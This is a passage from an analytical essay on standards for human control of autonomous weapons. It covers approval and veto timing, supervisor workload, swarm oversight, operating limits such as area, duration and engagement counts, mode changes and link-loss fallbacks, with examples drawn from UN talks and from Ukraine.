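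The American directive allows an operator to select a column like this as one target group. A standard could allow it too if the operator has seen every vehicle and can exclude any of them, and if approval expires and can be cancelled separately for each vehicle. It should also limit the size of the batch, because the chance of at least one mistake grows with each vehicle added. If each identification has a 98% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, a batch of 12 has about a 22% chance of containing a mistake. An operator who sees "98%" twelve times is unlikely to work that out, so the display should show the figure for the whole batch.

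A commander who approves a class of targets, such as "tanks of this model in this valley", has not reviewed any particular tank. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the core problem with autonomous weapons: the user does not know or choose the specific target, or the time and place of the attack. In the sequence of states, class approval would let the weapon go from searching to committed by itself.

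An in-the-loop standard should therefore require the interface to reject any approval that does not identify a particular object. The standard would still allow class decisions. The commander's decision about the valley may be a sensible operating limit, but a weapon operating under it is on the loop or out of it and has to meet the requirements for that mode. When the UN group adopted its report in September, Turkey stated that the text should not be read as "requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. A government can hold that view and still accept that an approval means approval of a particular object.

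Some instructions cover both a batch and a class, such as "this convoy and any vehicle that joins it". The vehicles already in the convoy are a batch, while those that join later are a class because nobody has seen them yet. Each vehicle that joins should need its own approval.

The last hard case is an approver who sees only a recommendation, such as a red map symbol labeled "hostile, 96%", and has no way to judge whether it is correct.

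An operator can rely on a machine for information and still be in control. Horowitz and Scharre consider a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range to be in control, even though the pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers. In their view, an operator in control combines the sensor data with other knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the situation. The pilot might know, for example, that an airliner is due on that route. The person looking at the red symbol has no such knowledge, and so has no basis for reaching a different answer from the software's.

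Designers can check an approval step by taking a case in which the software is wrong and asking whether anything on the display would reveal the mistake. If nothing would, even a perfectly careful operator will approve the attack. The designers then have to give the operator independent evidence, or accept that the software alone identifies the target and prove that it is accurate enough to do so.

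### Whether the approver could have refused

The general argument behind these cases is that an approval counts as a human decision only if the person could reasonably have refused. Horowitz and Scharre describe someone who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. The person would press the button whatever the target was, and Horowitz and Scharre consider this control "far from meaningful" even though a human fires the weapon.

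To refuse a bad nomination, an operator needs enough information to recognise it, enough time to act and the freedom to say no. An operator who lacks any one of these is in much the same position as the person with the light bulb. Boardman and McNeish include all three among their six dimensions of human control. The others are the ability to affect the system, an understanding of its state and the ability to predict its behaviour. They also discuss "nominal human control", in which people are there mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame and have little or no influence on what happens.

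Taken literally, "could reasonably have refused" would exclude an officer's approval to shoot down a missile seconds from hitting a ship, because no sensible officer would refuse. That approval surely counts, so the phrase has to mean that the officer could have recognised and refused a wrong target, such as an airliner, in the same circumstances. This reading is also easier to test, because a trial can include simulated airliners.

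People disagree about how much information a human needs before approving an attack. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, asked for "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area". Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked this since at least the invention of the catapult. They would require enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and would let several people share the work, each responsible for their own part. Requiring full awareness is clearly too strict, but sharing the work is safe only if somebody has recently looked at the evidence on the specific object to be attacked. An analyst may assume that the pilot will check the target, while the pilot assumes that the analyst already has.

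An operator reviewing a machine's proposal needs more time than a soldier looking directly at a person, because the operator has to understand the proposal, compare it with the evidence and consider what is nearby. Soldiers who enter a room are therefore only an apparent counterexample to the time premise. They may have a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian, and Horowitz and Scharre still regard them as exercising control. Operators also have less time for each proposal if others are waiting. Experiments and wartime reports give some reason to doubt that operators use the time they have.

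Freedom to refuse is the hardest premise to turn into a product requirement. It means the authority to decide that an object does not meet the conditions for attack, not the freedom to follow personal preference, because soldiers have to obey lawful orders. A designer can make refusing as easy as approving, and require a written explanation for refusals only if approvals also need one, but the rest depends on the armed service. A separate requirement could state that "the armed service shall not penalise an operator for refusing a nomination in good faith."

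A commander who ranks crews by how many targets they approve would defeat the purpose of requiring human approval, even if the software stayed the same. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the NATO research group concluded that meaningful human control is part of a complex system of people and technology, not a simple attribute. One unit could exercise real control while another, using identical consoles, approved whatever appeared on the screen.

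### Whether minimum review times cost lives

A standard might set a minimum review time to give operators time for a meaningful decision, but the delay could be fatal to the people the weapon is defending. Suppose a ship detects a missile 9 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. The missile will hit in 30 seconds. If the ship's defences need 18 seconds to stop it, the crew has 12 seconds to decide, so a mandatory 15-second review would make them act too late. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive weapons, which exist because some attacks may leave too little time for people to respond.

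The objection succeeds against an enforced delay, in which the approval control does not work until 15 seconds have passed. It is much weaker against a design minimum, under which a weapon counts as in the loop only if it normally gives the operator at least 15 seconds before the chance to act is lost. The operator may still approve in three seconds when the case is obvious. The ship in the example could not meet the design minimum against this missile, so the government could not describe its defences as in the loop. The defences could still respond without an enforced wait, but they would need to operate in a supervised mode and meet the requirements for that mode.

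Delay can also be harmful in attack. In Brady's example, the nearest friendly troops were 40 kilometres away, yet personnel hundreds of kilometres from the strike controlled it closely by satellite radio. He objects to using procedures meant for attacks near friendly troops when there was no risk of hitting any. His objection to that safeguard is fair, but the distance to friendly troops is no measure of the risk to civilians in or near the convoy. A slow decision in such an attack usually lets some vehicles escape, which is a smaller loss than a ship and its crew.

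A standard could therefore set a longer design minimum for reviewing planned attacks than for urgent defence. An enforced delay would probably do little harm when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years. The decision is much harder when a patrol is under fire from a house, because a soldier may die during each extra second of review and a hurried approval may kill the family next door. No length of review removes both risks, so whoever sets the minimum would have to decide how to balance them and publish the reasons.

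## Human supervision with the power to stop an engagement

An on-the-loop weapon fires unless its supervisor stops it, so a supervisor who is confused, distracted or asleep has the same effect as one who has checked the target and decided to let the weapon fire.

A wrong attack goes ahead unless the supervisor has enough time to intervene, is paying attention and has a stop command that works. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) sets much the same conditions for effective supervision.

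### Fitting a stop into the time available

The intervention window is the time between the first warning to the supervisor and the last moment a stop command still works. The central condition for on-the-loop control is that all the steps leading to a stop fit within this window. The software must classify the object and alert the supervisor, who must understand the alert, decide and press the control. The command must then reach the weapon and take effect.

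Suppose a ship's gun is in automatic mode and its radar detects an object 6 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. It could be a missile, or a friendly jet with a broken identification transmitter. The object appears on the supervisor's screen at once, which counts as the first warning. The gun will fire when the object is 1.5 kilometres away. The intervention window is the 15 seconds the object takes to cover the 4.5 kilometres in between. The figures here and in the table are illustrative.

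| Step | Performed by | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the object | Software | 2 |
| Alert the supervisor that the gun will fire | Display | 0.5 |
| Understand the alert | Supervisor | 5 |
| Decide | Supervisor | 3 |
| Press the stop control | Supervisor | 1 |
| Transmit the command and halt the gun | Link and gun | 1 |
| **Total** | | **12.5** |

The chain fits with 2.5 seconds to spare. If two such objects appear together and the crew handles them in turn, the total is 25 seconds, which is too long. Software that classified both objects at the same time would help only a little, because the supervisor would still need nine seconds for each, and the second stop would take effect after 21.5 seconds.

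At 900 metres a second, the window is 5 seconds. The machine's steps take 3.5 seconds, which leaves the supervisor 1.5 seconds for work that takes 9, so the supervisor cannot use the veto in time. Even instant software and an instant link would not fix this, because 9 seconds is longer than the whole window. A better radar might, but it would have to detect the object at 12.75 kilometres to leave time for both the machine's steps and the supervisor's work.

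A standard must also define when the supervisor's window to intervene begins. In this example, a dot appears on the supervisor's screen at the start of the window, but the alert that the gun is set to fire comes 2.5 seconds later. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a 15-second window even though the supervisor has only 12.5 seconds after the alert. The specification should state both figures.

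The times in the chain should be slow-case times, not averages. If supervisors took 12.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, about one stop in five would come after the 15 seconds were up (assuming a normal distribution). It is safer to use the time within which 95 of 100 realistic attempts are completed. Testers should measure this over the whole chain, because adding up the slow case for each step assumes that every step is slow at once. That does sometimes happen, since a tired supervisor at the end of a night watch may be slow to understand, decide and reach for the control.

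*Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguishes between feasible and reliable actions that nuclear plant staff take by hand after a fire. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the available time, and one success in three attempts is enough to show that. It is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. By this standard, a demonstration in which one expert stops one attack would show only that stopping an attack is feasible.

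A related nuclear standard, listed by GlobalSpec, sets the time requirements an operator's action must meet before a safety analysis may count on it. Where people cannot meet them, the plant needs an automatic action instead. The first rule applies well to weapons, where a supervisor who cannot complete the steps to stop an engagement in the time available should not count as a safeguard. The second applies less well, because the automatic safeguard against a wrong attack is to hold fire, and a ship under missile attack may not survive doing so.

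### How many engagements one person can supervise

The window calculation deals with one moment. Over a whole watch, a supervisor also has to keep up with the flow of alerts:

> arrival rate × handling time < 1

If each alert takes nine seconds of human work and one arrives every nine seconds, the supervisor is busy 100% of the time, and any bunching of alerts creates a queue that never clears. With one alert every 20 seconds, the supervisor is busy 45% of the time, which looks comfortable.

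A product below one is not enough, because alerts do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, averaging one every 20 seconds, and the supervisor takes them in order, about 38% will wait longer than the 2.5 seconds the example has to spare, and those stops would come too late. Reducing that share to about 4% requires an average gap of 150 seconds, which makes the product 0.06. When the window is tight, the product may therefore have to be very far below one. An enemy can lengthen the waits by sending missiles together or by adding cheap decoys to keep the supervisor busy.

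Research on people supervising several vehicles points the same way. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. They also examine a formula called fan-out, which estimates how many vehicles one person can manage:

> fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

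Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run unattended before its performance drops too far, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore it. If a drone can run for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can manage five drones. But vehicles also wait when the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time. Two minutes of waiting would cut the number of drones one person can manage from five to three.

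In a test of the idea, 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each oversaw four simulated drones on strike missions. The simulation ran several times faster than real time. In its most automated version, the computer armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Counting the waiting time reduced predicted capacity by 36% in that version and by up to 67% in the others. Most of the waiting came from problems that operators had not noticed, not from queues. In a version that gave advice on scheduling conflicts, operators became so absorbed in the advice that they neglected the aircraft.

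The percentages are rough because only three people used each version, and the researchers measured delays, not how many wrong strikes people vetoed. The finding about unnoticed problems still matters a great deal for on-the-loop weapons, because missing a warning from one leads to an attack, whereas failing to notice a drone waiting for a new route only wastes time.

No one has found a number of vehicles per supervisor that suits every task. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* cites earlier estimates of two to 12 and describes an experiment in which 24 people monitored between three and nine simulated self-driving vehicles. Coventry University, whose researchers worked on the study, reported that five vehicles were enough to keep operations efficient without overwhelming the supervisor. That figure is not a sound basis for a weapons standard, because the participants were monitoring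 suburban traffic and the study deliberately left out the work of intervening.

A limit for weapons should be based on the window and should count engagements, not weapons. The next table applies the earlier chain to objects that appear together, at three speeds. It subtracts the machine's 3.5 seconds and divides the remainder by nine.

| Speed of the objects | Intervention window | Time left for the supervisor | Engagements one person can check |
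|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m/s | 30 s | 26.5 s | 2 |
| 300 m/s | 15 s | 11.5 s | 1 |
| 900 m/s | 5 s | 1.5 s | 0 |

These are upper limits because they assume a supervisor who notices every alert immediately and moves from one to the next without pausing.

### Supervising a swarm

A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate among themselves, so one person can direct many of them with a single order. The best evidence that this works comes from a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the programme's final field exercise, held at a US Army training site in November 2021. A single commander wearing a virtual-reality headset sent more than 100 air and ground robots, some simulated, to search buildings and deal with mock enemies.

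Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title. They used body-worn sensors to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds, and only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates showed overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours.

For a supervisor with a veto, when the overload occurs matters more than the total time spent overloaded. The longest period of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, or 17 of the 15-second windows in the example above. The commander was struggling with a failing communications network at the time and had only 30 simulated robots, so the size of the swarm was not the cause. A supervisor is most likely to need the stop control when something is going wrong, which is when this commander had the least attention to spare.

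The result also provides little evidence about vetoing attacks. The study's two commanders had helped build the system and had worked on it for four years. The robots recognised targets by printed tags, which is far easier than recognising them on a real street. Above all, the commanders gave orders to groups of vehicles. One described feeling "red lined" when he had to keep picking individual vehicles because he could not trust the system to choose, and a mistake could have endangered the safety crew.

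Checking attacks one by one is work of that second kind. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating high-risk operations, recommends that people supervising large teams of aircraft set the mission's aims and constraints, handle exceptions and give authorisations, and leave time-critical movement to the aircraft. This is sensible for flying, but for attacks it leaves open how many exceptions can arise at once. If 40 drones each find a target in the same ten seconds, one person spending nine seconds on each check would need six minutes.

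A swarm can therefore operate under human-on-the-loop control only if its software spaces out its attacks. The drones could all search at the same time, but each would have to wait for a free place in the supervisor's queue before starting its countdown. The supervisor also needs a single command that halts the whole swarm, but this does not replace individual checks, because it limits the damage only after the supervisor has noticed a mistake.

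Changes in the size of a swarm can make it harder to supervise, separately from the size itself. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of up to 24 simulated drones and asked which colour of drone had vanished. Accuracy fell when the number jumped by eight or more from one clip to the next, while steps of two made little difference. After small reductions, people still reported a higher workload than the smaller number would normally cause. The task was simple, and software could do it in practice, but the results give a reason to limit how many weapons can join a supervisor's group at once.

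### Requirements for the warning and the stop

The sample requirements below use illustrative numbers, as before. They begin with the warning:

> In supervised mode, the weapon shall not fire until at least 12 seconds after it has alerted the supervisor to that engagement.

In 2019 the ICRC suggested a safeguard of this kind, under which the operator would always receive an alert and enough time to intervene before an attack. The gun could meet a twelve-second requirement in the slower example, where the alert comes 12.5 seconds before firing, but not against the object moving at 900 metres a second. It therefore could not engage that object in supervised mode, and the crew would have to choose openly between holding fire and using a mode not described as supervised.

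The alert should mark the object, show the evidence and count down to the moment of firing. Designers should put all this in one place, because a supervisor with nine seconds does not have time to search three screens. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of displays for drone fleets, observes that many interfaces scatter information across camera feeds, data panels and maps, which makes it hard to keep a coherent picture.

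The stop control comes next:

> One press of the stop control shall halt the engagement within one second, whatever state the targeting software is in.

If the stop command runs through the same software that chose the target, a single fault can cause a wrong attack and block the attempt to stop it. Close-in naval guns offer a model for avoiding this. Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy* that their supervisors could physically disable any gun that stopped responding to commands. A US standard for industrial robots, which the ICRC describes, similarly requires an emergency stop that overrides every other control, cuts power to the moving parts and stays in force until someone resets it by hand.

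The manual reset prevents the system from resuming an attack that the supervisor has stopped. Suppose a supervisor stops an attack on a friendly helicopter, and the radar then loses the helicopter for a second and finds it again. The software may treat it as a new object and start a new engagement. The stop should therefore cover anything that appears where the original target could plausibly be, until the supervisor lifts it.

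Cutting the power stops a gun from firing, but it could make an armed drone fall on people below. The robot standard addresses a similar danger by requiring that a loss of power not release a hazardous load. A weapons standard should define the state each weapon enters when stopped, such as a gun with its firing circuit open or a drone that breaks off its attack and flies to an empty holding area.

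Accidental stops are more serious here than for a weapon that waits for approval, because a ship could lose its defences in the middle of an attack. One way to reduce this risk is to provide two controls, a button that cancels one engagement with a single press and a covered switch that halts everything. Lifting the cover takes a moment, so testers would have to include it when they time the full stop.

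> The display shall confirm within half a second that the weapon has stopped, using a signal from the weapon itself.

A "stop sent" message shows only that the control station sent the command. The NRC includes checking that an action had the desired effect in the time the action takes, and a weapons standard should do the same. In the 15-second example, half a second to see that no confirmation has come, one second to reach a backup control and half a second for a hard-wired stop would bring the total to 14.5 seconds, so the crew would just have time for a second attempt. A remote weapon has no hard-wired backup, so stopping it depends entirely on the link.

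The limit on numbers needs enforcement by the weapon, because a busy supervisor is badly placed to notice that there is too much to supervise:

> In supervised mode, the weapon system shall not start an engagement if the supervisor already has the maximum number of engagements open.

This rule could let a missile through during a massed attack. To reduce that risk, a commander can add supervisors and give each one a sector. Adams and colleagues had two commanders split the area on only one shift. The commander they measured had his lowest average workload of the exercise on that shift, but communications failures that day also left him with little to do for long periods. The sectors should not overlap, or each supervisor may assume that the other is checking.

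Handover between shifts is the last item:

> The system shall not transfer supervision while an engagement is open. The incoming supervisor shall confirm the operating limits, the active stops and any known faults before taking over.

The armed service would need a separate rule on the length of a watch. In the DARPA exercise, shifts lasted between one and three and a half hours, and one commander's rating of his own fatigue rose from 18 to 67 during a two-hour shift. The incoming supervisor should also watch alongside the outgoing one for a few minutes, since Hunt and colleagues' results suggest that it is hard to go suddenly from nothing to a full screen. Both supervisors' stop controls should work during the overlap, because an extra control does less harm than a missing one. Aviation rules already require each pilot to have a quick way to disconnect the autopilot.

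### Whether supervision suits only defence

Some critics would limit even a weapon that met all these requirements to a narrow role. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, want a person to choose the target in most cases. They would accept supervision with a veto only for exclusively defensive weapons, such as Phalanx, Iron Dome and the German MANTIS gun system, when these protect people from incoming shells and rockets. They want more human control over weapons that loiter, swarm or learn, because such weapons are harder to predict.

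Existing autonomous weapons largely fit this view, and the ICRC found in 2019 that their users mostly switched on the autonomous modes for limited periods. The restriction also makes practical sense, because a supervisor with nine seconds can answer only simple questions. Speed, height and a flight plan may be enough to tell a missile from a friendly jet, but they don't help a supervisor decide whether the men beside a lorry are soldiers, or whether one of them is trying to surrender. A mistake that the supervisor misses is also likely to endanger fewer people over open water.

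But the label "defensive" is only a rough guide to whether a weapon meets these conditions. An interceptor battery next to a civil airport is defensive, but a mistake there could bring down an airliner. Schraagen points out that close-in guns also destroy friendly targets that match their criteria, and supervised air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft. A slow drone that gives its supervisor five minutes' warning before attacking a warship in an empty sea is offensive, yet it leaves far more time to stop the attack than a ship's gun does.

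Governments can also broaden the category. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed installations and platforms, though not to select people as targets. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version extended the exemption from senior review to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment. This considerably weakens the justification, because a gun defending an empty vehicle risks a wrong shot to save the vehicle rather than the lives of a crew.

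A standard would do better to state the conditions for supervised mode directly. It would allow this mode only against types of object that remain military, in places where a recent check has found few civilians, and when every step needed to stop an engagement can be completed in the time available. These conditions would exclude some defensive uses and permit a few offensive ones, which Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably not accept.

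Militaries reply that the speed of modern attacks leaves them no alternative, since no crew can approve an engagement in five seconds. In a footnote, Amoroso and Tamburrini largely concede this, accepting that some defensive functions may be too fast for people to follow. They suggest special rules for these functions, such as using colours on the display to show how closely each object resembles a known projectile.

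The reply is right about approval, but it doesn't support the case for supervision, because five seconds is also too short for a veto. Against such a missile, the human is out of the loop for the first engagement, and calling the gun supervised hides that. Protection has to come from the gun's operating limits, such as the sector it covers, the minimum speed of the objects it may shoot at and how many minutes the mode stays on.

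Speed is also a poor argument for supervised attacks on land, because the attacker usually chooses when to strike. The exception is a target that is about to kill someone, such as a rocket launcher preparing to fire. The commander then faces the same trade-off as the ship's captain, probably with more civilians nearby.

An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, makes a different case for autonomy, arguing that autonomous weapons are more important because the US military is preparing for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. This may justify building weapons that work without a supervisor, but not accepting a weaker form of supervision. A government persuaded by the argument should classify such weapons as out of the loop and hold them to the requirements for that mode.

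## Operation without a supervisor, and changes between modes

A weapon that operates without a supervisor still depends on a human decision, but one made before activation and without picking out a particular target. Boulanin and colleagues point out that the surroundings partly trigger such a weapon. Its users can only decide what kinds of object it may attack, in what area, for how long and how many times.

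According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the UN talks asked governments whether people can exercise judgement and control indirectly, before the system selects a target. An automatic transcript of the September 2026 session, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records several answers. Israel held that people can exercise judgement through a system's design, its parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Singapore argued that constant human control is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Even the ICRC, which wants strict new rules, accepted that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. In its view, the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

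The ICRC's test is hard for operating limits to meet. An order that allowed a drone to attack tanks "anywhere in the theatre until further notice" would formally limit the drone but would not control its effects in any particular attack.

The UN drafts leave the strictness of the limits open. The ICRC told delegates that the measures under discussion set no maximum area or duration, and that some of them require only that a user "can" impose a limit. Bangladesh worried that such wording would turn essential safeguards into options, while Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. A technical standard can be firmer:

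> The weapon shall not activate in unsupervised mode until an authorised person has entered a value for every operating limit. It shall not accept "unlimited" as a value.

### Setting each limit

*Target types.* This limit protects objects whose status the weapon cannot judge. The ban on targeting people that the ICRC proposes would also cover weapons that a person's "presence, proximity or contact" triggers. For vehicles, a standard could require a list of permitted models and a ceiling on mistakes:

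> In trials, the weapon shall misidentify no more than 1 in 100 civilian vehicles of each listed type as a permitted target.

The word "each" matters because the weapon could have a good average and still mistake most combine harvesters for tanks. The limit can also fail when the weapon identifies a tank correctly, because the crew may be surrendering, friendly troops may have captured the tank, or it may be parked beside a school.

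An area boundary keeps the weapon away from places that nobody has checked. It has to limit where harm can occur as well as where targets can be, since hitting a tank just inside the line may injure people just outside it.

Position error is the main technical weakness of a geographic limit. Suppose the permitted area ends 300 metres from a village, and jamming forces the weapon to estimate its position with an error that grows by 10 metres a minute. After half an hour, it could attack a vehicle in the village while its own records showed the attack inside the permitted area.

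> The weapon shall not engage unless the expected area of harm lies inside the boundary by more than the weapon's current position error.

A false satellite signal can shift the estimated position without increasing the estimated error, so the weapon also needs a second, independent way to check where it is. Civilians could still drive into the area even if navigation were perfect.

A time limit on unsupervised operation reduces the chance that the situation has changed since a person last looked, so it should run from that last look. If a reconnaissance aircraft searched the area at noon and the crew launched the weapon at 12:40, a one-hour limit should end at 13:00, not 13:40.

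> The weapon shall not start an engagement unless impact will occur within the time limit, measured from the last human check of the area.

The time limit fails if a restart resets the clock. It also doesn't protect against changes that happen before it expires, such as a column of refugees arriving ten minutes after launch.

A limit on the *number of engagements* caps the damage when the weapon keeps making the same mistake. The draft before the UN experts in September no longer included this limit. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked to restore it, and the ICRC denied that it was redundant. The limit does look redundant for a single munition that destroys itself on impact, but it matters for guns, reusable drones and groups of munitions. A group of 40 munitions limited to one attack each can still make 40 attacks.

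> The limit shall apply to all weapons activated under one decision, taken together.

Munitions that cannot communicate cannot keep a shared count, so the only dependable limit on them is the number that the crew launches. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that in a network, the sensor that finds a target and the weapon that attacks it may change with the circumstances, so it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination will form the autonomous weapon. Each component that can fire should therefore enforce the limits itself, whatever the rest of the network sends it.

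*Self-deactivation.* The other limits are of little use if the weapon remains dangerous after reaching them. Under the December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS, the weapon could destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Destruction in the air may hurt people below, and deactivation may leave explosives in a field.

A backup can reduce the number of scattered mines that stay live. By the CCW's figures, if one mine in ten fails to destroy itself, the backup must work in 99 of every 100 of those cases to leave only one live mine in 1,000. This assumes the backup is no more likely to fail when the main mechanism has failed, but if both depend on the same clock, one fault can disable both.

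> The weapon shall enter its specified safe state within ten seconds of reaching any limit, using either of two mechanisms that share no component.

The rule against changing mission parameters prevents the weapon from extending its own mission, for example by searching the next valley after finding nothing in the first.

> The weapon shall not widen any operating limit without a command from an authorised person.

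The weapon may still narrow its limits, and should do so when its position error grows. An inspector can compare the stored limits before and after a mission, but identical values do not prove that the weapon behaved the same way throughout. If the identification software learns during the mission, it may begin to accept tractors as tanks even though the target list still contains only "tank". The standard should therefore also prohibit changes to the identification software during a mission.

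According to the UN transcript, Turkey said in September that the corresponding paragraph of the final UN report does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". This is sensible for navigation, such as flying a drone around a storm. Self-protection is riskier, because a drone that attacks whatever threatens it may hit something that was never on its target list. A standard could let the drone evade a threat but attack it only if the authorised parameters already permit that.

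### How area and duration bound the risk

A commander can estimate the combined effect of these limits with a short calculation:

> expected misidentifications = encounters with protected objects × chance of misidentifying each one

The number of encounters depends on both area and time, because some objects are there at the start and others arrive later:

> encounters = area × (objects per km² at the start + arrivals per km² per hour × hours)

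Suppose a drone searches 20 square kilometres of farmland for tanks. Each square kilometre contains two civilian vehicles at the start, and one more arrives every hour. Over two hours, the drone could encounter 20 × (2 + 1 × 2) = 80 civilian vehicles. If it has a 1% chance of mistaking each one for a tank, the expected number of misidentifications is 0.8. The chance of at least one is about 55% if the errors are independent.

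| Limits | Encounters | Expected misidentifications |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km², 2 hours | 80 | 0.8 |
| 20 km², 1 hour | 60 | 0.6 |
| 10 km², 2 hours | 40 | 0.4 |
| 10 km², 1 hour | 30 | 0.3 |

Halving the area halves the risk, but halving the duration reduces it by less, because that prevents only some of the arrivals. Duration matters more where traffic is heavy, such as on a main road.

The same formula can turn a ceiling on risk into operating limits. If a ministry accepts no more than 0.01 expected misidentifications per mission, a drone with a 1% error rate must encounter no more than one protected object per mission on average. On this farmland, that allows a two-hour search of a quarter of a square kilometre. At sea, with one civilian boat per 100 square kilometres and one more arriving in that area every two hours, it allows a two-hour search of 50 square kilometres, which is 200 times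 the area for the same weapon. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, observe that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use would be permissible, and that context and limitations of use usually matter far more.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the traffic figures. On a market day, the farmland might contain ten civilian vehicles per square kilometre at the start, which would raise the first result in the table from 0.8 to 2.4. The commander should therefore use a high estimate based on recent observation. If the drone may pass the same tractor several times, the error rate must cover all those passes. The formula also omits bystanders near real tanks, so it gives only the minimum risk to civilians. Limiting the number of engagements limits how many mistakes can lead to attacks.

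### Changing from one mode to another

If a weapon can operate in more than one mode, the standard must govern the changes between them as well as the modes themselves.

> The weapon system shall enter a mode with less human control only on the command of a person authorised to order that mode.

Under the rule, the software may not drop supervision on the grounds that it has calculated that the threat is serious or that the supervisor has stopped responding. Changes toward more human control can be easier, and any operator should be able to make the weapon wait for approval again. On a ship under attack, this could let a missile through, so the display must immediately announce the change to everyone who relies on the gun.

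The change between modes may be the most dangerous moment, because it reverses the effect of the operator's inaction. For example, a ship's gun is waiting for approval to fire at an object that might be an airliner. The operator has doubts and does nothing. An officer then switches the gun to supervised mode because missiles are approaching from another direction. If the object's nomination as a target carries over, the operator's inaction, which had kept the gun from firing, now allows it to shoot the object down.

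> A change of mode shall cancel every open nomination and approval. If an operator has refused an object, the weapon shall not engage it until a person has reviewed it again.

The display should show which mode the weapon is in, what it will do if nobody responds, who ordered the mode and when it will end. Before a remote weapon enters unsupervised mode, the operator also needs to see the operating limits in full and be told that the stop control may no longer work. Friendly units nearby need to know the area and the end time.

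A mode with less human control should end automatically after a set time. For example, a captain might order supervised mode for 20 minutes, after which the gun again needs approval to fire unless the captain renews the order. The gun should give a warning about a minute before the change, so that the crew don't first learn of it when they need to fire.

### What the weapon does when the link fails

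Losing the link can change a weapon's mode without anyone ordering it. A supervised drone becomes unsupervised if it keeps attacking after its link fails. To prevent this, the drone has to detect the failure before it fires.

Suppose the drone gives 12 seconds' warning of an attack, and its software treats the link as lost after 10 seconds of silence. If the link fails 3 seconds after the warning, the software will not react until second 13, one second after the drone fires. The supervisor's stop control will not work during the last 9 seconds before firing.

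> In supervised mode, the weapon shall not fire unless it has received a valid signal from the supervisor's station within the last second.

This rule lets an enemy stop the drone from firing by using a jammer. It has little effect on a ship's gun with wired controls, but a remote drone may lose much of its military value.

The US directive and safety guide already address parts of this problem, with limits on new targets and old approvals. A full standard would have to choose among four behaviours:

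- **Hold.** The weapon stops attacking and waits for the link to return. This suits a gun on the ground or a drone over an empty area, but the drone will eventually run out of fuel.
- **Return.** The drone flies to a place that the operator chose before launch. It needs reliable navigation and a route that does not carry explosives over a town.
- **Self-neutralise.** The weapon makes itself harmless. This is the obvious last resort, provided that it doesn't fall on anyone.
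- **Finish an approved attack.** The weapon continues towards the object that a person approved, as long as the approval is still valid and the weapon has tracked that object without a break.

The right sequence of fallback actions depends on the mission. A drone over open sea might hold for five minutes, return if it has enough fuel, and otherwise neutralise itself. The commander should set the sequence before launch, and the control station should display it from then on. When the link fails, the station should also show the drone's last confirmed position, the action it is due to take, and the latest time at which it could still attack. Operators cannot stop the drone at that point, but they can use this information to warn anyone in its path.

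When the link returns, the weapon should report what it has done and wait for an operator to confirm its mode. Otherwise, a queue of old commands could arrive all at once, including an approval for a target that has since moved.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a hard test for these rules because both sides have a strong incentive to build drones that keep working under jamming. In terminal guidance, an operator chooses a target and software steers the drone over the final part of its flight. Wood and colleagues use "last mile targeting" for AI in systems that have only limited autonomy or that lose contact with their operators.

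*Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports a Ukrainian defence adviser's warning that Russian drones can navigate using stored images of the terrain, so jamming satellite signals affects them less. This kind of navigation does not require the drone to select a target. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (УНН, 2026), an article from a Ukrainian news agency, states that AI also helps drones and missiles recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

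Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, goes further, reporting that Russia attacked Kyiv on 2 December using autonomously guided drones and that some Russian designs need no operator to find, choose and hit a target. The two accounts are compatible, since a drone may be able to select a target but do it less well than a person. But her report does not establish that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets that day, because "autonomous guidance" can also mean navigation.

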